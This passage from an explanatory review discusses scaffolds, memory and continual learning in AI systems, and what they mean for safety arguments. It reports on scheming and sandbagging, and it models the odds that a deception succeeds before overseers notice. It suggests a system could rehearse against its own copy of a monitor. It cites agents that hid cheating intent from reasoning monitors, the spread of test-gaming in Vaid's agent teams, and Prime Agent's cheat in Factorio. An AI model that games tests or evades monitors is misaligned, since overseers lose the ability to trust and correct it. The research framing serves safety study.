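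There is still limited evidence on how wide that range is. Prime Agent's developers also tried it on nine long-context tasks, including coding. Prime Agent beat another general scaffold on eight of them when both used the open model GLM-5.2. With Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it beat the model developers' own coding agents on six of nine, mostly by small margins. In a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, the choice of scaffold made little difference to the final records compared with the noise between runs.

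## Does an assembled system keep what it learns?

A system can finish every ARC-AGI-3 game without becoming better prepared for a game it hasn't seen. When Fox and colleagues tested PRO-LONG, for example, they gave the agent a fresh session and an empty workspace for each game, so nothing it learned in one game could help in another. Testing the third mark of adaptability, keeping what was learned, requires problems that recur.

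### Ways to store experience

If the model's weights stay fixed, a system can store what it learns only outside the model. The simplest store is a file of notes that the agent writes and the scaffold adds to later prompts. A scaffold can also save records of whole attempts and retrieve those most similar to the current task, or collect working programs in a library. Some scaffolds, such as Continual Harness, also rewrite their own instructions.

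The best-known early skill library belonged to Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the building game Minecraft. GPT-4 wrote a short program for each new skill, such as making a pickaxe. Once the program worked, the scaffold saved it with a description. For a later task, the scaffold looked up programs whose descriptions were similar to the task, and GPT-4 could call them from new programs.

Notes are easy to write, but they pile up until the system has to shorten them. An early agent in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) kept its memory as prose and compressed 2,416 entries into 106. Later runs kept scripts that read the board and simulated the game. Agents in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) also saved executable models in 22 of the 25 public games. An agent can test a program more easily than a note before saving it, but the program may be useless for a slightly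 different task.

### Puzzles that come back

The most direct test so far is the benchmark in *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, November 2026), a stream of 200 puzzles built from 25 of ARC-AGI-1's rules. Each rule appears eight times, always with a new grid and in a new conversation, and sometimes after a gap of more than a hundred puzzles. The agent sees a label that identifies each puzzle's rule but doesn't describe it.

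The agent starts with only the input grid. It loses one point for each demonstration it requests and one for each wrong answer. It can have up to eight of each, and it loses the full 16 points if it fails the puzzle. A system that remembered every rule perfectly would lose no points when a rule returned.

After the stream, Lenton and colleagues freeze the system and give it two tests of 100 puzzles each. One uses the 25 familiar rules with new grids, and the other uses rules that never appeared in the stream. To isolate the value of memory, they also run the same system with its memory wiped before every puzzle:

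share saved = (cost with memory wiped − cost with memory kept) / cost with memory wiped

If the wiped system spends 20% of its budget and the system with memory spends 5%, memory saves 75%.

### One rule, from discovery to reuse

In one ARC puzzle, the output repeats the input grid once for every coloured cell in it. Suppose an agent buys two demonstrations, works out this rule and submits the right answer, then meets the rule again thirty puzzles later. By then it could have lost the rule in several ways, all of which Lenton and colleagues observed with other rules.

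The agent may never have saved the rule where later sessions can find it. Prime Agent discards what an agent stores during a session unless the agent marks it as global. The instructions explained this, but in 600 sessions with GPT-6 Luna, the agent never marked anything as global.

The agent may also have saved something unhelpful. Hermes loaded its saved skills on nearly every return, but they mostly contained general advice about solving puzzles. Even a correct rule can be of little help if the note ends with an instruction to confirm it against the demonstrations, because the agent then has to buy a demonstration again.

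Even a good note is useless if the agent doesn't see it again. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash, another model tested in Prime Agent, saved a written rule for all 25 puzzles. But the scaffold showed at most six entries per session, and it picked them before it had any information about which puzzle was next. On 154 returns to a puzzle with a saved rule, it showed that rule only 40 times. The agent solved the puzzle on all 40 of those returns and spent 10.6% of its budget on them, compared with 23.7% on the other returns. OpenClaw's agent wrote between 47 and 84 notes per run when told to save useful material, but it read a note named for the current puzzle on only 1 of the 329 returns in its logs.

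Finally, the model may fail to use what it finds. In one experiment, the small open model Qwen3.5-9B had access to programs that GLM had written. In 27 of its last 50 puzzles, it opened a program that gave the right answer, but it solved only 17 of those. In two cases, it ran a correct program on a grid it had copied incorrectly.

### Familiar rules and new ones

The main experiments compare several kinds of memory, using the same models. A "demonstration cache" saves every demonstration the model has bought and replays it for free. A "program library" also saves a program for each rule once that program reproduces the demonstrations, and runs it first when the rule returns. Ordinary code handles the storage in both. With "expert guidance", Prime Agent gets written instructions to carry out the program library's procedure itself. The table shows the share that memory saved on the two tests.

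| System | GLM, familiar rules | GLM, new rules | Qwen, familiar rules | Qwen, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Agent as released | 12% | 0% | −1% | −1% |
| Demonstration cache | 44% | −2% | 37% | −1% |
| Prime Agent with expert guidance | 74% | 7% | 3% | −1% |
| Program library | 81% | 5% | 65% | 3% |
| Weight training | not tested | not tested | 57% | 29% |

Without guidance, Prime Agent's memory saved less than keeping the demonstrations. With GLM, it still saved 25% on familiar rules and 8% on new ones across three separate runs combined. A function that Prime Agent uses to review its memory failed to load in these runs, but installing it later made no difference beyond chance.

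The results with guidance show that the scaffolds could already store solutions. With GPT-6 Luna at high reasoning effort, Prime Agent, Hermes and OpenClaw as released showed no measurable savings on familiar rules, but with guidance they saved 62% to 72%. Even without guidance, the agents had information showing that puzzles would recur and that demonstrations reduced their score, but they did not infer that they should store a tested program for each rule.

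Memory helped much less with new rules. In the table, only weight training has savings clearly above zero for them. Memory could have helped more, because the same 160 small functions underlie both the familiar and the new rules, and an agent could in principle collect these functions and recombine them for a new puzzle.

Lenton and colleagues tried to encourage this by telling GLM to keep a library of small, reusable functions. GLM saved 75 functions, but 21 of its 25 puzzle programs called a single function that contained the whole solution, and only one function was used in two programs. They then gave GLM the 131 functions behind the familiar rules. It used them in fewer than a tenth of the puzzles, with no measurable savings. GLM therefore largely failed to store reusable functions, and it also made little use of good ones when it had them.

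To train the weights, Lenton and colleagues let Qwen play, had GLM write a reply to each situation Qwen reached, and trained Qwen on those replies. Qwen then solved about 49 of the 100 puzzles with new rules, up from 19. Part of this gain came from learning to operate Prime Agent, since untrained Qwen solved 31 in a simple loop without the scaffold. The training cost about $1,250. Training Qwen on puzzles from two users' streams instead of one raised the saving on new rules from 29% to 40%.

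This is good evidence that weights can store lessons that apply to new problems, but it doesn't show that a system can teach itself this way. Two methods that didn't use GLM's written replies failed to train Qwen reliably. GLM's replies also came to 21.3 million tokens, 162 times what fits in Qwen's context window.

Lenton and colleagues partly addressed this difference by putting all 71 files that GLM had written into every one of Qwen's prompts. Memory then saved 64% on familiar rules, about as much as weight training, but only 2% on new ones. However, the files were mostly solutions to particular puzzles, whereas the training data included GLM's reasoning, so the experiment didn't compare the same lessons stored in files and in weights.

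Early results on harder tasks look similar. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro played 120 newly generated levels based on 15 of the public ARC-AGI-3 games. It solved 65.8% of them with the Prime Agent scaffold, whether or not the scaffold kept its memory, and 25.8% without the scaffold. The scaffold helped Kimi play each level, but what it stored from earlier levels gave no measurable benefit. In a small pilot, the system used a stored world model to win the game ft09 on its last four visits without calling Kimi, so reuse can work well when the system has saved the right program.

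Most of these experiments used small or cheap models. Stronger models may be better at deciding what to save, as GPT-6 Astra's precise notes on ARC-AGI-3 suggest, but Continual-ARC hasn't tested them.

### Evidence from practical work

Lenton and colleagues point out that models already know a great deal about coding and office work, so gains on memory tests based on such work may come from drawing out old knowledge instead of storing anything new. Stored lessons can also go out of date. In their review of the field, Lenton and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues (2026) found severe forgetting in self-improving agents as the tasks changed.

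Dwarkesh Patel described similar problems in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), after spending more than a hundred hours trying to build AI tools for editing transcripts, choosing clips and drafting essays. When he rewrote a model's bad paragraphs, its suggestions for the next ones improved, but this was lost by the end of the session. Summaries didn't solve the problem. After Claude Code compacted a long session into a summary, it would often undo an optimization that had taken a lot of work, because the summary left out the reason for it.

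Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes on the mistake. Nobody learns to play that way, however good the notes become. The analogy is strongest for skills that are hard to put into words, and it fits the ARC puzzles poorly because a short program can express a puzzle's whole rule.

### Can stored text replace learning in the weights?

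The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a more general argument in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. He distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge, and argues that a model can't build much new knowledge without changing its weights.

One of Byrnes's thought experiments starts with a model whose training data contains nothing about linear algebra. Someone then puts several linear algebra textbooks into its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't answer difficult questions that go beyond the textbooks, for the following reasons:

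1. The ideas depend on one another. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without understanding matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without matrices.
2. A model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. If it doesn't already know these ideas, earlier layers have to work out the basic ones before later layers can use them, and there aren't enough layers for the whole chain.
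3. The model can write down partial results, but its weights are the same when it produces the next token. Its own notes are then just more textbook, which it has to interpret from the beginning.

A human student also finds the textbook unintelligible at first. But the student's brain changes over weeks of study, so the same sentences start to make sense.

In the comments below the post, one commenter disputed the third step, arguing that the model could turn a difficult insight into a simple explanation that its early layers can absorb quickly, and then build on it. The commenter added that reinforcement learning could reward a model for writing explanations that suit it. Byrnes replied that no text could explain eigenvectors well enough within a single pass. They therefore disagree about how much a well-written explanation can shorten the chain of reasoning. Nobody had run the linear algebra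 experiment, but the commenter agreed that current models would fail it.

Schuurmans's universality proofs don't settle whether an assembled system keeps what it learns. Byrnes accepts that a model with enough memory can imitate any computer, but doesn't think this shows that the model would understand the mathematics.

In Continual-ARC, only weight training helped much with new rules, which fits Byrnes's view. Byrnes also cited a consensus among mathematicians that language models hadn't produced useful new concepts. But if OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is as original as Moshkovitz first thought, it counts against the strong form of Byrnes's claim, unless OpenAI retrained the model while it was working on the proof.

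*Learning, Fast and Slow*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, describes learning from the context window as fast and light on compute, but typically unable to match the gains from updating the weights. Updating them can make a model lose old abilities as it learns new material. The paper proposes using both methods.

### Better notes and periodic retraining

Developers could train models to take better notes. *When Memories Get Good*, a post on LessWrong, proposes rewarding a model both for writing useful memories and for understanding them later, with a penalty for length. The writer hadn't tested the idea and warned that the notes might become too dense for people to read. Such training could address the failures in Continual-ARC where an agent saved the wrong thing, but not those where the scaffold never showed the agent its note.

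Developers can also periodically move what a system has learned into the model's weights. In a reply to Patel, one of the writers of the forecast *AI 2027* describes a gradual path in which developers train the model again every week, and eventually every day, on more and more data from real work. According to a discussion in the publication Transformer, this doesn't require training a model from scratch, because developers can continue training an existing one and mix in older data to limit forgetting. In February 2026, the company Sakana AI published another approach, which trains a second network to turn a document directly into a small update to a model's weights.

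Ryan Greenblatt, who built the 2024 program search for ARC-AGI-1, doesn't think human learning on the job is different in kind from what models can do. People notice that something went well or badly and adjust. Models can do this through reinforcement learning, but they are worse at judging their own work and need more examples. He expects both weaknesses to shrink and thinks many tasks don't depend much on learning on the job.

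Byrnes's argument allows for periodic retraining, because the training code would then change the weights. But Byrnes doubts that a closed group of language models could come up with useful new concepts and train them into their own weights. The failed attempts to train Qwen without GLM's replies are weak support for that doubt, since Qwen is so small.

In a June 2025 essay, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does, for any white-collar work. The *AI 2027* writer gave the same odds of this happening by the end of 2028. In a December 2025 update for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel expected companies to release early versions of continual learning within a year, but thought reaching human level might take another five to ten years.

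### Does external memory hide a weakness?

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that external memory is inadequate and that long context windows and retrieval can mask the absence of real long-term memory. They use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a system uses its strengths to compensate for a serious weakness and so appears more generally capable than it is.

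One test gives equal weight to ten cognitive abilities, including storing new information in long-term memory. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, but *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) lists both at zero on every part of long-term storage. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* compares this deficit to anterograde amnesia, in which people function normally from moment to moment but can't form new memories.

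The LessWrong post *A bad definition of AGI* objects that the test disables external tools, which makes GPT-5's score of zero unsurprising. If a system can store new information only outside the model, a test that removes that storage can't measure how well the system remembers. Hendrycks and colleagues have good reason to exclude tools when measuring the model, but that score is weak evidence about the assembled system.

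Wiping the store and measuring what changes is a fairer test of the whole system. By that test, the masking charge was right about the scaffolds that Lenton and colleagues ran with GPT-6 Luna as released. With expert guidance, the same scaffolds reused their saved programs on familiar rules, so the charge was wrong about them in that case.

But reusing a saved program is an easy case. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, another ICML paper from 2026, introduces a benchmark that also tests whether a system can replace outdated beliefs, combine new facts with old knowledge and recognise what it doesn't know.

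An assembled system therefore only partly meets the third mark of adaptability. It can solve a returning problem with much less work, but in these tests it usually needed people to specify what to save and how to find it again. People have to write this guidance only once for each kind of task, but the version for grid puzzles didn't carry over directly to games, so Lenton and colleagues had to write another.

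## Does the safety benefit of weak fluid intelligence survive in the whole system?

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 hardly scored on unfamiliar games alone, but learned many of them once they could run code and keep a record. Results like these put pressure on the hope that weak fluid intelligence makes AI safer. The challenge has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Language models have weak fluid intelligence.
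2. Weak fluid intelligence limits how dangerously a model can behave.
3. Search, memory and tools make a system adaptable even when its component model has weak fluid intelligence.
4. Therefore, the limit on dangerous behaviour doesn't hold for assembled systems.

### Who holds these premises

*What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* gives only cautious support to the claims that models have weak fluid intelligence and that this limits the danger. The essayist thinks models have some fluid intelligence, and sees only about a 20% chance that its weakness will seriously slow AI progress.

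One commenter on the essay came close to the premise about scaffolds. They compared language models to System 1, psychologists' name for fast, intuitive thinking, and described scaffolds as attempts to build System 2, which is slow and deliberate. They drew no conclusion about safety. Another commenter agreed that weak fluid intelligence is good for safety, provided it doesn't create an "overhang", a stock of unused resources that a new method could suddenly exploit.

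The claim that models have weak fluid intelligence is less true now than when the essay appeared. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on ARC-AGI-3 without tools or retained reasoning. The claim still fits many cheaper models, and the models tested on Continual-ARC were poor at saving lessons they could reuse on new puzzles.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. The evidence that scaffolds make systems adaptable comes mostly from puzzles, games, mathematics and programming. A loop that helps a system learn a maze may not help it deceive an overseer. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues that these abilities can't be separated. On that view, nobody can build a general AI that can engineer nanotechnology but can't deceive, just as nobody can build a driving AI that can handle red cars but not blue ones.

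That may be right about a fully general AI. Today's assembled systems adapt much less evenly, because a loop helps most when failures have minor consequences and the system can find out why it failed. Whether a loop restores a particular danger therefore depends on whether those conditions hold for that danger.

### Planning a deception

The essayist's main hope concerns scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its overseers' aims while working against them. Successful scheming may require very good general reasoning, because overseers can at the same time test the model's abilities, look inside the network for signs of deception, monitor it with specialised AIs, and secure the computers it runs on.

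A loop could make up for poor planning with repeated attempts. But a failed deception differs from a failed puzzle attempt, because somebody may notice it. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and overseers notice a failed attempt with probability q and then shut the system down. If the system can keep trying,

P(success before detection) = p / (p + q(1 − p))

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and overseers notice 20% of failures, the system has about a 5% chance of succeeding before they catch it. If they notice only one failure in 1,000, that chance is 91%. If feedback raises the chance per attempt to 10%, the system has a 36% chance of succeeding before it is caught, even when overseers notice 20% of failures.

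A loop is therefore most dangerous when the system can practise unobserved. The agents that learned ARC-AGI-3 games did most of their trial and error in a simulator, and one of Rodionov's agents apparently practised on a second copy of the game. A system with its own copy of an automated monitor could similarly revise its behaviour until the copy no longer flagged it. Human overseers are harder to simulate because their reactions vary and the system sees few of them.

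The essayist similarly claims that a model could hardly decide to sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test, without leaving signs for some layer of oversight to find. The exception would be a model that could do complex reasoning in a single pass through the network, before writing anything down.

Commenters on Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information* (2023) disagreed about how much reasoning a model can do in one pass. One cited research in which models couldn't reliably combine even two facts internally. Another replied that models forced to answer immediately still get almost all difficult questions right, and need written reasoning only for the hardest ones.

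A loop lets the model spread its reasoning over many passes if a single pass isn't enough. The model must then store the intermediate steps, which gives overseers more to inspect. But the stored text may not reveal what the model is doing. According to Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that a monitor could detect cheating by reading a model's reasoning. After they added the monitor's verdict to the training reward, strongly optimised agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intent.

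### Behaving predictably in unfamiliar settings

A model that can't work out a new situation might fall back on habits its testers have already seen, but they may not know which habit it will use. For example, GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as a version of Breakout, which few people would have predicted from the rules.

Much simpler systems also behave in unintended ways when their surroundings change. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* describes an AI that learned to collect apples while avoiding monsters. There were many monsters during training, so it also learned to collect shields. When researchers moved it to a world without monsters, it kept collecting them. Another AI learned to find a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, it tended to choose the gem. The colour and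 shape had always appeared together in training, so the training didn't determine which one the AI would follow.

These systems had little ability to adapt but could still pursue the wrong goal competently. Weak fluid intelligence is therefore poor evidence that a system will behave predictably. A loop in which the agent checks its theory against a record of its moves may even help, because the agent is more likely to notice that it has mistaken another game for Breakout.

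The loop makes it harder to foresee how a system will reach its goal. Nobody had tested for the cheat that Prime Agent saved as a skill in Factorio, because it didn't exist until the system discovered it.

Stored skills also undermine a simple reason for trusting tests. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, distinguishes learning from competence. An expert who could no longer form long-term memories could still solve problems brilliantly. Similarly, a released AI system can be fixed software that is highly competent but learns nothing in use, so the version people test is the version they run. But if the system keeps notes or rewrites its prompts, its behaviour depends partly on what it has written since the test, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

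Drexler's framework also suggests a remedy. Computer memory is physically separate from the rest of the system, so operators can let the system remember things during a task and wipe its memory afterwards. The system would then lose the benefits of experience, which were large for familiar rules on Continual-ARC. Operators who want an agent that improves with use therefore have to accept that it will be less predictable than a fixed one.

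### Slower progress and sudden jumps

The essayist describes two ways AI could affect AI research. It could make programmers much more productive while progress still depended on expensive experiments and human judgement about which to run. Or it could understand the field's principles well enough to overtake the best researchers. Weak fluid intelligence makes the first, slower outcome more likely. In one version of that outcome, companies speed up research perhaps tenfold over years of hard work.

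Loops reduce this benefit where results are quick to check, as they were when AlphaEvolve sped up existing code. They reduce it much less if checking an idea means training a large model. FunSearch scored about a million programs. If each candidate needed a day-long training run, testing even a thousand one after another would take nearly three years. Researchers can run experiments in parallel, which takes more computing power, or try ideas on small models first, though the results may not hold for large ones.

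Slower progress could also end abruptly. One commenter on the essay predicts that a slowdown would push companies to look for other kinds of AI that learn faster from less data. When somebody found one, capabilities would jump before safety researchers were ready. The commenter points out that Google DeepMind's approach to safety assumes there will be no large discontinuous jumps.

The essayist has much the same worry. A more efficient method could arrive when companies already have huge amounts of data and computing power, and safety techniques developed for language models might not work on it. The method might also be easier to steal than today's models, because more of its value would lie in a few algorithmic secrets rather than in trained weights.

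Scaffolds are another possible source of jumps. Switching scaffolds raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points without any retraining. Anyone with the code for a better scaffold can use it immediately with existing models. Slow progress in training models therefore doesn't guarantee slow progress in what people can do with them.

But scaffolds may also make a later jump in ability smaller. If developers regularly try to get as much as possible out of current models, they discover hidden abilities early, while those abilities are still limited. Otherwise, the abilities could build up unnoticed until a good scaffold made them all usable at once. A new kind of learner would still be a risk, though, and it could immediately use the tools and permissions people had set up for weaker models.

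### The case for systems made of parts

Drexler makes the most detailed case that combining AI components can be safer than building one powerful agent. In his Comprehensive AI Services model, general intelligence belongs to a coordinated pool of services. Each service performs certain tasks, such as translation or engineering design, and some develop new services. The pool could perform any task without any single agent needing all the abilities.

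Drexler's controls work at the boundaries between components, so they don't require anyone to understand the neural networks inside them. A component can't pass on information it never received, however it encodes its messages. Developers can test each component separately and have independent ones check each other's work. They can also monitor which services a system calls on. A system that organises food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food, but a request for help synthesising neurotoxins should trigger a warning.

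Drexler also expected components to lack abilities unrelated to their jobs, because developers would remove anything that used computing power without helping with the task. For example, an efficient translation system would never plan a route for a vehicle.

This expectation has not held up well. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a forum post written more than four years later, criticises the report for neglecting foundation models, large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. In many current scaffolds, the components are separate calls to the same model with different instructions, so the translator can also plan routes and write code. These components are also less useful as independent checks because they tend to make the same mistakes.

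This criticism applies less to the controls on information and tools. A model with no network connection can't send an email, even if it can write a good one. Removing parts of a system can also greatly reduce its abilities. For example, GPT-5.5 scored much lower without PRO-LONG's log. But removing parts becomes less effective as a control as models improve, because a model as strong as Claude Fable 5.2 can do well with very few of them.

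People also control a search by choosing its goal and its checker, as they did for AlphaEvolve. They had less of this control in ARC-AGI-3, where the models had to infer the goal and GPT-6 Astra wrote its own program to check its predictions. When an environment gives clear feedback, a capable agent can build much of the checker itself.

Drexler acknowledges that services working together could develop unintended, agent-like behaviour even if each one is stable and limited. He argues that developers could avoid this more easily than they could contain a self-modifying superintelligent agent, but says the conditions for avoiding it need more study.

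### Can anyone read what the system is thinking?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a stronger claim for a kind of scaffold they call a language agent, which stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. Their main example is Smallville, a town simulated in 2023, where each agent has a written backstory with its occupation, relationships and goals. The scaffold records what happens to the agent and gives the important memories to a language model, which writes a plan for the next day. An overseer can read the stored text to find out why the agent did something.

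Written goals might also prevent mistakes like collecting shields when there are no monsters. If an agent's goal file mentions only apples, and its plan includes shields as protection from monsters, the agent has no reason to collect shields once the monsters are gone. An estimate by Joseph Carlsmith implies a roughly 10% chance of catastrophe from loss of control if humanity develops artificial general intelligence (AGI). Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the rise of language agents should reduce that estimate by about a factor of ten.

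The reduction seems too large, because a written goal controls a system only as far as the model follows it. In Factorio, Prime Agent cheated despite readable written reminders not to. A reader of the forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper also raised concerns about the security of the underlying model and whether such agents would be too slow to compete.

Competition was also central to the discussion of Christiano's post. Christiano expected models to imitate human steps of thought and combine them, and was willing to bet that step-by-step reasoning and tools would improve performance by growing margins. People could understand the tasks that the parts of such an agent solve and how those parts communicate. The forum user habryka instead expected developers to train agents directly on long, complicated tasks. The model would then plan internally, and its written reasoning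 would become a less faithful account of what it was doing.

By late 2026, there was evidence for both predictions. Tools had become very valuable, as Christiano expected. But some of the best results relied on information that outsiders couldn't read. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which preserved what ARC Prize calls an "opaque reasoning state" that its staff can't see.

Astra scored much lower in the Standard harness, where it had only its visible notes, but keeping everything readable probably hurts performance less than that score suggests. Astra did almost as well in the Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, and summaries alone closed most of the gap in Lencevicius's small experiment. If plain-language summaries work nearly as well as hidden reasoning, developers could keep most of the benefit of memory and let outsiders inspect what is stored. ARC Prize hasn't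 published a test that separates the effect of summaries from that of hidden reasoning for Astra.

Even visible notes can be hard to follow. In one game, Astra recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The numbers 8 and 10 refer to the colours of moving parts, so the note makes sense only to someone who knows the game. Agents can also produce more text than anyone will read, as in the longest PRO-LONG logs. Other models can help read this material, but they may miss the same things.

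Scaffolds that models write themselves create a further problem for inspection because they change during use. A person who approved Continual Harness at the start of a game would soon be responsible for a scaffold they hadn't reviewed. Still, a saved skill is easier to find and remove than a behavior stored in the weights. People can therefore oversee self-written scaffolds if they review the changes and can reject them, but every review slows the adaptation that makes these scaffolds useful.

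### General intelligence from many limited agents

Most of the systems discussed so far are assembled by one developer. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents from many developers working together, in which no single agent is generally intelligent.

They give the example of a financial report. One agent coordinates the work, a second finds news and company filings, a third extracts the revenue and income figures, and a fourth runs code to analyse the trends. The coordinator then combines the results. The group can do the whole job even if each agent is limited in what it knows or which tools it can use.

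Tomašev and colleagues think general ability could emerge gradually as agents gain skills, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better orchestrator, a program that divides tasks and assigns them to agents. People might not notice right away, because no single model would have crossed a threshold. The researchers suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across many subjects. Another possible sign is a stable cluster of agents that communicate heavily with each other.

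The patchwork account explains how a group could become broadly capable better than it explains how the group could handle something new. An orchestrator can send a tax question to a tax specialist, but no specialist exists for a truly new problem. The orchestrator would have to break the problem into familiar parts and combine the answers, which may itself require fluid intelligence. GLM-5.3 Flash largely failed at this kind of recombination on Continual-ARC, even with a library of useful functions. A stronger orchestrator might do better, but then the group's ability to handle new problems could depend mainly on its most adaptable member.

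A patchwork of agents may also be easier to govern than a single powerful model. People can monitor the messages between agents, and an operator can slow or stop them if activity spikes. Tomašev and colleagues propose markets in which each agent has a verified owner and access only to what its role requires. These controls depend on the agents working inside a managed environment. Agents that communicate over the open internet could avoid them, and human reviewers might not keep up with the volume of activity.

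### When well-behaved agents form a team

The patchwork account is a hypothesis about abilities, but there is experimental evidence that a group can behave differently from its members. Vaid, of Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments in which AI agents solved programming problems. Each problem had one faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code specifically to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

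Working alone, 7% of agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams, the models' weights stayed the same, but agents could read a record of their teammates' code, with each submission labelled as accepted or rejected. When the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

Being in a team explains only part of the difference between 7% and 94%. The team instructions included a sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave single agents that sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated. Seeing a cheat also mattered. In another experiment, one accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1.

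Catching the cheat didn't reliably stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat, nearly always labelled as rejected, cheated too. They had seen in the record a method that passed the test. This matters for the argument from weak fluid intelligence because an agent that would never have thought of a trick may still be able to copy it, so a trick that one agent invents or finds by luck could spread to a whole team.

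Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. With one planted cheater, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

In a separate experiment, the habit did carry over within a single conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. This supports Drexler's idea of limiting what a system carries from one task to the next, at least for this kind of misbehaviour.

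Teams can also pass on good behaviour. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when there was no warning. One message from an honest agent about the faulty test reduced this to 12, and two messages reduced it to 2. Warnings were much less effective once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. In that case, 82% of agents still cheated after one warning.

The experiments are limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so a model's trait can persist in a team. It may not persist in every team, or for every version of a model. Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5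 did.

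## Should safety assessments test the model or the whole system?

Testing Vaid's agents one at a time would have missed most of the cheating that spread through their teams. Tests for dangerous abilities have a similar weakness. Before releasing an advanced model, developers check whether it could help with things such as hacking or biological weapons, but they have to run it in some scaffold, so a low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or only that the scaffold didn't bring it out.

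Testers can use the best scaffold available on release day, but they can't test the ones people will write later. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes two related problems. Testers may assess components separately when the danger comes from combining them, or they may test a system with restricted access that somebody later connects to stronger tools.

### An early estimate of the hidden gain

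Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much a finished model could still gain. They reviewed scaffolds, tools, prompting methods, ways of choosing among answers, and fine-tuning, which is a small amount of extra training. Ten points on a mathematics test and ten on a general knowledge test aren't comparable, so they converted each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain":

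compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the computation needed to train a model that does equally well without the enhancement. If a model with a calculator matches an unaided model that took five times as much computation to train, the calculator's gain is 5.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and often could calculate only a minimum gain from published results. For example, GPT-3.5 with a tree-search scaffold called LATS beat GPT-4 with simple prompting on the HumanEval coding tasks. They estimated that training GPT-4 had taken ten times as much computation as training GPT-3.5, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training computation. The scaffold required no extra training, but it used about 80 times as much computation per problem.

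"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" reviews techniques that improve a model after its initial training, such as scaffolding and tool use. Most of them improved performance as much as training with more than 5 times the compute would have, and some as much as training with more than 20 times the compute. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. People who can't afford to train a leading model could therefore afford to improve one, and rules that apply only to large training runs would not cover them.

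The measure works poorly for agent scaffolds. If a task requires browsing the web or running code, a bare model can't do it however much training it has had, so C′ doesn't exist. Some of the existing figures are also unreliable. Davidson and colleagues put the gain from LATS on one question-answering test at about 400 by extrapolating from only two data points. Inventors also tend to report the benchmarks on which their methods look best.

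The estimate is now a rough guide to what worked in 2023, but people still cite it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, cited gains of five to twenty times in its 2025 paper *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. "Elicitation" means getting the best performance out of a finished model.

The 2023 paper's practical advice has held up better. It recommends testing a model with the best enhancements available, treating the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, and adding a safety buffer, which means restricting the model before its measured ability reaches the dangerous level. Anthropic's 2023 policy had such a buffer. Under that policy, a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts, and reached a threshold if it passed half of the tasks.

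### What testers have measured since

Later studies that compared scaffolds directly have had mixed results. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), Pimpale and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

Starace then ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve web browsing and reading files. The simplest scaffold alternated between reasoning and acting, another had the model write a plan first, and a third split the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by only 6.

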